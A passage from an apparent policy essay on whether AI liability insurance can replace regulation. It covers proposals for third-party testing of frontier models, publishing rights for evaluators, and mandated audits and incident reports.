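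Another worry is that lawmakers will treat insurance as a substitute for direct regulation. Weil would keep public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. Some developers are asking for more. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June 2026 for rules like those for aircraft. Under these rules, a qualified third party would test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed. Anthropic also proposed that evaluators generally be free to publish their concerns, provided they protect confidential information. An insurer could write the same freedom into its policies, but only a government could keep an uninsured model off the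 market.

Schwarcz and Wolff reach a similar conclusion from the record of cyber insurance, and want the law to require audits, tests and incident reports. Such laws would also make an insurer's job easier, because a competitor couldn't win over a developer by dropping an audit that the law requires. But the law would have to cover the quality of the tests, because an insurer learns little from an audit that confirms a developer ran 50 badly chosen tasks.
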